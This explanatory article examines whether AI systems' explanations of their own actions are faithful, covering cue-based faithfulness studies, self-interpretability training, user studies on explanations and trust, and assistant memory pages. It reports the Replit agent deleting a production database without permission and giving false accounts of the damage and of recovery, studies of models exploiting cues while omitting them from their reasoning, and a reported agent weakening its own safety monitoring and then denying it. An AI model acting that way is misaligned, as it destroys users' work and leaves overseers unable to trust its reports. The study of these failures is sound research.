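Lemkin had spent nine days building an application by describing to the agent what he wanted. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission.

The agent's first report was misleading. The agent had run the command that cleared the database, but Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes it as writing that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" since Lemkin's last visit to clear the data.

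After deleting a database, Replit's AI agent wrote that it had run the command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty", as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from Lemkin's screenshots. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming the deletion and calling it unacceptable. The panic is much more doubtful, since nothing in the published accounts shows why the model chose that command. The stated reason is also puzzling, because if the database already appeared empty, something else must have gone wrong before the command ran.

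The agent gave Lemkin wrong information about recovery. It told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also told him there were no automatic backups, but heise online reports that there was one. It exaggerated the damage too, writing that it had destroyed "months of work".

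The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback reverses database changes. But the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", Masad said in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Missing information seems a likelier cause of the agent's false advice about rollbacks than the deception SaaStr alleges, because a model without the relevant document can still answer confidently. Hackaday repeated the mistake, telling its readers as a fact that Replit had no rollback.

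### What a model can draw on afterwards

When a language model is asked why it did something, it writes a new piece of text. If its context still contains the conversation, the commands it issued and their results, it can report them much as a person would after reading them. The Replit agent could have determined from its context that it had run the command.

A language model explaining its actions can also draw on its training data, which includes many examples of people explaining their mistakes. People who have broken something often say they panicked. A model can reproduce that explanation whether or not anything in its computation resembled panic.

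The calculations that actually caused the command do not appear in the text. Some traces of them may remain available during a session, because a model's later words depend partly on internal states it calculated for earlier ones. But ordinary training does not check a model's descriptions of its calculations against the calculations themselves, so there is little reason to expect the descriptions to be accurate.

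Users can ask a model about events that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit its advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never given. The post warns against treating a chatbot's apology as a sign that it is reflecting on something it did. By contrast, SHRDLU, the block-moving program, replied that it could not explain an event missing from its record.

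Reasoning that a model writes before it acts, called a chain of thought, is better evidence of its reasons than an explanation written afterward, which cannot have caused the action. The model generates each word from all the words before it, so if Ana's assistant writes "the user prefers the aisle" and then requests a seat, that sentence is part of the input that produces the request. Even so, the sentence may not have affected the request, or the reasoning may leave out what did.

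A log of tool calls would have shown Lemkin the database command immediately, though not why the model issued it. Replit's *How to vibe code* describes a similar record for users, with a history of checkpoints that show what changed and a rollback screen that lists what it will restore, including the database. Some chat assistants list memory sources for a similar purpose. But the Replit guide also suggests that users who are unsure whether to roll back ask the agent to compare the options, which is close to the question the agent got wrong in 2025.

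Replit has also made the safety of its users' data depend less on the agent's honesty or knowledge. For most apps, the agent now reads live data only through a copy it cannot change, according to Replit's *Production databases*.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

To test whether a model's stated reason is its real one, researchers need to know the real reason. They usually can't find it by inspecting the network, so they supply one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

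Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the cue changes 40 of its answers. In 10 of those 40 cases, the model acknowledges the cue in its reasoning. In the other 30, it argues for B from chemistry or history without mentioning the professor. The model's score is 10/40, or 25%. The 60 unchanged answers don't count because the cue had no visible effect on them.

The score depends on some assumptions. A few of the 40 answers might have changed to B by chance, even without the cue. The test also misses cases where the cue made the model more certain of an answer it would have given anyway. And a model that mentions the professor may still give false reasons in the rest of its explanation.

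Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they made option A the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude tended to choose A for the new question too, and gave arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

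Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering, which might have made their stated reasons more accurate. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of cue. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training taught models to exploit such cues for a higher score, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

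*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and compared this computation with the model's own explanation. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct and probably appeared often in the model's training text, but the network had not used it. Counting how often the model mentioned a cue could not have revealed this mismatch, because the prompt contained no cue.

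### A cue that resembles a memory

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, most of them recent at the time. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. The newer DeepSeek model had a higher rate than the older one, as did the newer of two Qwen models, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

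The kind of cue made a large difference. The table leaves out the sixth cue, which only changed the order of the options and rarely affected the answer.

| What the cue told the model | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
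| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The cue that models acknowledged least often, which was about the model's own earlier answer, is also the one most like a memory entry, such as the note in Ana's assistant's context that she booked the aisle before. The comparison is imperfect because Ana's note is about a user's preference. Still, it suggests that models may be particularly unreliable at reporting the influence that users of a learning assistant most need to know about.

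Young suggests that models mention stolen answers more readily than a professor's opinion because training has taught them to flag rule-breaking. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a sharper contrast when they tested DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the reasoning. For the main results, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. On the professor cue, this method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Apparently, the models often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as their reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young maintains that model rankings are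 stable across the two.

The wording of the cues matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, and Young thinks more explicit cues may partly explain the difference. A single figure for how often AI in general reports its real reasons would therefore mean little.

Users who read only the final answer may also see less than the researchers did, because the reasoning is separate from it. A rougher count based on keywords found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but brevity could account for some of it, since an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to repeat all the reasoning.

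### Reasoning that does little work

Mentioning the cue does not show that the rest of the reasoning mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step affected the answer of a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a very small model by current standards. The model gave the answer the cue suggested on 37% of questions without the cue and 95% with it. When the cue was present, in most cases none of the written steps had an important effect, because the cue had almost entirely determined the answer before the reasoning began.

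*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. If the reasoning had led to the answers, it should have differed too. After the researchers removed statements about where each answer came from, the two pieces of reasoning were still 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Overall similarity is a crude measure, though, because two long arguments can differ only in one decisive sentence. The removed statements may also have contained some models' real reasons.

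None of these experiments used the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models leave a cause out of their explanations. The experiments also used questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas an assistant that books a flight or edits a program has many more possible actions and many more influences to report.

### When a missing cause is only an omission

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the cue test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network performs a huge number of operations simultaneously, so any readable account of its calculation must leave most of them out. An explanation might omit the professor and still describe considerations that affected the answer.

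Researchers first ran the standard test on three small models, using three kinds of cue, and at least 80% of the explanations failed, which is the usual result. They then put the failed explanations through other tests. One replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see whether the model's answer changed. For one model and cue, it changed in 60% of cases, so the written reasoning had mattered in those cases even though it never mentioned the cue. Another test made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes similar tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, delete steps or insert errors and see what happens.

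Zaman and Srivastava also found that a cue can influence a model's answer through reasoning that doesn't mention the cue. A professor's opinion might lead a model to generate arguments for B, which might then lead it to choose B. In Ana's case, the aisle entry might prompt the assistant to write that an aisle seat makes it easier to get up during a flight. That reason could contribute to the booking, but it wouldn't help her find the entry she needs to correct.

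They also argue that models often mention the cue if they get more attempts. They generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of explanations would mention the cue. For the professor cue, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts for Google's Gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts barely helped when the cue was a pattern of black squares or a tag in the question's data.

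The 90% figure is compatible with a low chance that any single explanation mentions the cue. If each explanation independently has a probability *p* of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at only 13%, 16 attempts give 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%, but someone who asks once would still miss the cue 87% of the time. The experiment does show that the model can mention the professor, so it may be possible to train it to do so more often.

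### Training models to report their own weights

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that the researchers knew exactly, then asked the models about them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. A character called Macbeth, for example, chose between flats described by five attributes, such as natural light and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They scored each flat by multiplying its attribute values by their weights and adding the results. If light had a weight of 80 and ceiling height −40, a flat with values of 0.5 and 0.2 would get 40 − 8 = 32 from those two attributes.

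Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights the character gave to each attribute. The models learned to choose as the characters would. In separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the models' answers and the weights they actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions that had not learned the preferences did little better than guessing, so the accuracy did not come from general knowledge of what people like in a flat.

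The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the reported weights accounted for about 55% of the variation in the real ones, up from between 25% and 29%. The training also made the models better at reporting preferences they had before the experiment. This matters most for an assistant, because its preferences were not set by an experimenter. But a report that gets the weights roughly right can still be wrong about which attribute decided a particular choice. Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim to know whether the models arrive at their reports by examining themselves.

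In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a version of the cue test as a training exercise. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

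On questions it had not seen in training, the copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 8.9%, largely because it almost never predicted that removing the hint would make a difference. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, scored 58.1% when predicting Qwen's answers. Qwen's advantage suggests that a model can use information about itself that another model lacks, although the comparison covers only two models.

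The new questions had the same format and the same kind of hint as the training ones, so this result provides little evidence about other influences. A second experiment tested a harder kind of generalization. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe features of the original's internal state, of the kind a sparse autoencoder extracts. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the feature would be active, with 100 meaning a perfect correlation.

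| What the model had to describe | Without training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Features left out of the training set | 36.4 | 45.1 |
| Whole internal states | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Differences between two internal states | 21.0 | 32.0 |

The untrained scores are slightly inflated because they count the best of five attempts. The skill carried over to a kind of internal state that the training had not included, but the descriptions remained far from exact. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each type of question, so they did not test whether learning to describe features helps a model predict the effect of a hint.

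Other researchers have trained models on explanations directly. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), this training raised measured faithfulness by 0.09 to 0.29 points in 13-billion-parameter models. Training the same models to give correct answers often had almost no effect on their explanations or made them worse, so a model that improves at a task does not necessarily get better at explaining itself.

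A model might learn to mention every cue, including those that had no influence. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that guards against this. The researchers compare the model's answers with and without a cue, then rewrite its reasoning to say whether the cue changed the answer.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, quoting MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI trained a model to produce confessions, rewarded it only for their honesty and did not penalise it for the behaviour it confessed to. OpenAI's researchers called the early results promising, but others questioned how far anyone should trust a model's truthfulness even after such training. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's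 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

Li and colleagues warn that users should check such self-reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Their trained model was wrong about the effect of a hint roughly one time in six, which they could tell only by removing the hint and running the question again. Rerunning a flight search this way is easy, but testing a command that deletes a database would require a copy of the database.

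## Experiments on whether reasons help people understand and check an assistant

Most people will read an assistant's stated reason and decide whether to accept the result, and few will rerun the request to test whether the reason is the real one. A true reason may not help them decide well, and an empty or false one may still persuade them. Researchers have studied these effects by showing people the same decisions or answers with different explanations and comparing how well they understood or judged them.

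### Four questions about one decision

A context-aware program acts on what it senses, such as the user's location, instead of waiting for a command. Its users may not know what it sensed or what rule it applied. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested four types of explanation for such a program, each answering a different question.

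Suppose Ana's phone silences calls if her calendar shows a meeting and she is at the office, or if it is after 10 p.m. and the phone is charging. At 3 p.m., during a meeting at the office, she misses a call. She could ask:

- **Why did the phone silence the call?** Her calendar shows a meeting and she is at the office.
- **Why did it not ring?** It would have rung if she had been away from the office or had no meeting.
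- **What if she took the meeting at home?** The call would ring.
- **How can she get the phone to silence calls?** She can be in a meeting at the office, or charge the phone after 10 p.m.

More than 200 people saw examples of the program's decisions with explanations, then took a test of how well they understood the program. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. People who saw "why not" explanations understood less, though they still performed adequately. The other two types of explanation did not have a comparable benefit.

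The example of Ana's phone may help explain this. The "why" answer gives her a complete rule and the two facts that satisfied it, both of which she can confirm herself. She has to work out the rule from the "why not" answer. The "what if" answer covers only one case, and the "how to" answer lists both rules without connecting either to the call she missed.

The program was simple, and its explanations came automatically from its own decision process, so the results apply to true explanations of a small program. They don't show whether the extra trust would have been deserved if the program had made mistakes, or whether participants would have noticed the mistakes.

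### Explanations that contain no information

Explanations may raise trust without improving understanding. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing.

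In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives.

Ten people used a version without explanations. Ten received uninformative explanations. For example, the app asked for their age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten were told that the app used these details to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake, and saw its confidence level for each recommendation. Everyone then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

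| Participants out of 10 who... | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed with this | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations produced almost as much trust as real ones, though fewer people felt strong trust. More worryingly, eight of the ten people who had learned nothing about the algorithm thought they understood it. A designer who relied on such ratings might therefore conclude that the empty explanations worked better.

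The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The choice of salad is also hard to interpret, because the supposedly empty explanation included a promise that users would get the best result by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to wording that merely looked like a reason.

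The effect may also depend on the task. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at Eurovision. They gave some participants "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People who already have an opinion about a song can compare a reason with it, but few people can estimate the calories in a lunch they have seen only on a screen.

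Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or only from its presence. None of the larger experiments below made this comparison.

### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how these explanations affect people who don't know the answer themselves. They define an explanation as details that support the answer, whether or not those details helped produce it.

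The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, the participant ended up agreeing with it. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant noticed only after checking its sources.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight questions, all with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, though participants did not know this. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with links to three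 sources, and one with both an explanation and links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong, so someone who always agreed with Theta would score 50%.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
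|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Accepting wrong output is called overreliance. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up by almost nine points.

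The explanations still raised overall accuracy slightly, because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by less than 5. Theta was wrong half the time, and explanations would look better with an assistant that is usually right, because people would have more right answers to accept, even if they were no better at spotting the wrong ones.

Participants were also more likely to agree with Theta's wrong answers than its right ones when they saw only the answer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, whose correct answers tended to sound less plausible. The high overall rate of agreement with wrong answers may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparison between the four versions is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned versions to questions.

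Explanations may have done little to help people judge the answers because participants found wrong answers as well justified as right ones. When they saw only an explanation, they rated how well Theta had justified its answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it was wrong and gave an explanation, 27.6% did.

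Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is just under half. People agreed with wrong answers in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions helped some readers reject the answer, but most still accepted it, although checking it required only simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues did not add these contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

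Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link either. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in only 37.0% of the cases where they opened a source, compared with 24.2% of those where they didn't. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Opening sources roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes.

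### Watching the same agent through two interfaces

Theta only answered questions. An assistant that acts for a user raises other issues, such as what it has already changed and whether the user can still stop it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined these issues with TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate other programs by clicking and typing.

TaskVM shows the task as a set of facts beside the live screen. For each fact, it lists the value the user wants, the value currently visible in the program, and whether the agent must leave that fact unchanged. If Ana asked an agent to move a meeting and it failed, she could see that the calendar still showed the old date, even if the agent had reported success. She could also edit the desired date, pause the agent or return to an earlier checkpoint. TaskVM marks actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a message.

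The 37 participants, mostly university students and researchers, used both TaskVM and a chat interface, which showed the agent's screen with a chat window for progress reports and instructions. They completed three tasks with each, such as liking a particular post or changing a reply to a calendar invitation. Partway through, the experimenter changed the instructions, for example by naming a different post or asking them to undo an action.

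Participants watched recordings rather than a live agent, with the same steps and errors in both interfaces. Their instructions determined which prepared branch they saw, and if an instruction matched none of the branches, an operator guided the participant back to the script. This kept one interface from seeming better merely because its agent happened to perform better.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the agent at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. The largest difference was in whether they knew how to stop or redirect it (5.68 compared with 4.43). Trust was also higher with TaskVM (5.54 compared with 4.36). Participants were not significantly more likely to say that the system's state was clear and its behaviour predictable and understandable, although TaskVM's interface was designed mainly to show that state.

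Participants felt more in control with TaskVM than with chat, but their measured performance did not improve. With each interface, 12 of the 35 interventions that the researchers scored were correct at the critical moment, and 18 were correct by the end of the task. Participants used the extra controls in TaskVM. Eleven people rolled back an action with TaskVM, 17 times in total, compared with two people and four times in total with chat.

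The equal success rates should be treated with caution. By the end, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and even more if some people were better at the tasks than others. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but it is so regular that the way the tasks were assigned or scored may have influenced it.

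To measure understanding, the researchers interrupted some tasks with three multiple-choice questions, such as which actions had taken effect and what the current goal was. Participants first rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Sets with all three answers correct | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 45.0% (9 of 20) |
| Individual answers correct | 84.8% (56 of 66) | 73.3% (44 of 60) |

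With chat, average confidence exceeded the share of fully correct sets by 25.8 percentage points. With TaskVM, the gap was about half as large because accuracy was higher and confidence was almost the same. This suggests that people following an agent through chat may feel well informed when they are not.

But the gap depends on what participants meant by their ratings. Someone who reported 70% confidence may have expected to get about 70% of the answers right, not to have a 70% chance of getting all three right. If we compare confidence with accuracy on individual answers, chat users' confidence was about right (70.8% confidence, 73.3% accuracy), and TaskVM users were underconfident.

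The difference in accuracy is also uncertain. Only eight people answered questions under both interfaces, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the narrower gap as an observation and do not claim that TaskVM improved understanding. The effects on trust and perceived control are much better supported, but they come from a combination of displays and controls, so the study cannot show which part produced them.

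### When readers can check a reason

In these experiments, explanations helped most when readers could compare them with something else. The "why" explanations named conditions that people could compare with examples of the program's decisions. Readers could follow Theta's links to outside information, and when Theta contradicted itself, they could compare one sentence with another. EluciDebug's users could edit its word list and watch messages change folders, which may have contributed to their better mental models. The empty explanations in the meal app gave users nothing to compare.

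In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how people judge a model's answers when they cannot check them directly. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

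There were five groups of 25. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. The figures for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy, since half of the model's answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
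| A summary of that reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Giving arguments both for and against the answer was the only format that clearly led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Readers can compare the two arguments even when they cannot solve the problem. They also don't have to think of objections themselves, which is hard after reading a fluent argument for one side.

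Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for the one-sided arguments than for the full reasoning. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. Each acceptance rate comes from at most about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

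Passages from a source document may help people check an AI's answer better than an explanation does, because readers can see the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), researchers asked people to check AI answers against a PDF. Some participants also received relevant passages from the PDF, and others received an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster without reducing accuracy. But compared with the PDF alone, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers and trust the AI more, while passages made them accept fewer answers. People trusted the explanations no more than the passages or the PDF, so the added trust was in the AI that had produced the answers.

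When an assistant's reason concerns the user, the user may be the best person to check it. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built SpotMe, an assistant that watches the screen, listens to the user and decides whether to offer help. Sixteen people explored a website of public data with it and then read its reasons for stepping in or staying silent. They rated how well the reasons explained its interventions at 6.5 out of 7, but they still disagreed with some decisions, and one person told it not to stay silent next time.

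Some participants could not work out how SpotMe had reached its conclusions. The record listed the clicks, speech and screen contents SpotMe had used, but after reading that it had detected possible confusion, one participant asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" Users could judge whether the conclusion was true of them without learning how SpotMe had reached it.

The same applies to Ana's flight. If the assistant tells her that it chose an aisle seat because she prefers one, she can check whether that is true and look for the entry in her list. If it says that an aisle seat is the best choice for her, she has nothing to look up. But even the better reason lets her check only whether the preference is correct, not whether the entry caused the booking.

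### How seldom people ask for reasons

The chance to check an assistant is useful only if people take it. In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday intelligent software whose mistakes have minor consequences. The interviewees could often make sense of the software without explanations, and they tended to think reading one wouldn't be worth the effort. In a second study, 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

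This seems to conflict with the doctors who rated explanation as the most important feature of a computer adviser, and with CALO's users, who complained that it was opaque. But a doctor choosing an antibiotic has more to lose than someone choosing a song or, probably, an aisle seat on a short flight. The doctors and CALO's users were also answering general questions about what they wanted, whereas the diaries recorded what people wanted at the time.

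Chatbots may give people more reason to ask questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers.

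That figure is not directly comparable with the 7% because it includes people who told the chatbot it was wrong, as well as those who asked for evidence or confirmation. The data leave out users who read an answer and never replied, and do not show whether anyone checked elsewhere. A language model sorted the replies, and a person who reviewed a sample agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checking and disputing.

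Users who wanted to check an answer often had little to check it against. Of the answers they could respond to in this way, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The stored conversations may have lost some links that users saw. Even so, a phrase such as "studies show" is much like the meal app's empty explanations, because it sounds like support but gives the reader no way to find that support.

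People seldom want reasons, so an assistant could give them only when asked. This would save users' attention and avoid adding a persuasive argument to every wrong answer. But people ask when something surprises them, and not every mistake is surprising. Ana asked about the aisle seat because she had wanted a window seat. If the assistant had booked her usual seat on a fare that did not allow changes, she might not have asked until she needed to change the flight.

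## Memory pages in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each had a page where users could see what the assistant had stored. A page like this would let Ana look for mistakes before they cause a surprising booking.

In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories, which are separate notes that ChatGPT writes either at the user's request or unprompted. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new version of the feature in June 2026, says that such notes tend to go out of date. In the new version, a background process reads past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers, and users can read a summary of the result. When a trip ends, for example, the process should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The date shows when the trip is over, but ChatGPT would have no sign that Ana's knee had healed unless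 she mentioned it.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users see | A memory summary or the older list of saved memories | A memory summary sorted into categories such as work and interests | A list of topics, each in a short file |
| How they correct it | Type a correction, edit a saved memory or tell ChatGPT in a chat | Edit a detail directly | Edit a topic or tell Claude in a chat |
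| How they remove something | Delete it from the summary or list, and from the chats, files or apps that contain it | Remove the detail | Delete the topic or reset all memory |
| Who can use it | Controls vary by plan and region | Officially, adult subscribers in the US who use English | On by default for individuals, while organisations decide for their members |

Google began rolling out Gemini's memory summary in November 2026. Keverenge reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026) that it includes a history of changes. This history might show Ana when a wrong preference appeared. Keverenge also found that the page worked in a browser on a free account outside the US, despite the official limits. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes an older Gemini page that holds instructions users add themselves, such as "Remember that I don't own a car".

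Claude saves topics during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Each project has its own memory, so a seat preference from Ana's work travel project should not affect her holidays. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health or religion, and it never saves some details, such as criminal history. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, says users need to correct a mistake only once. If they fix a company's old name in one file, every later conversation should get it right.

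### One wrong preference in ChatGPT

Suppose Ana uses ChatGPT, and her March request has left information in four places: the chat itself, a saved memory that she prefers aisle seats, a line in the memory summary, and the airline's confirmation in her connected Gmail account. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several options with different effects.

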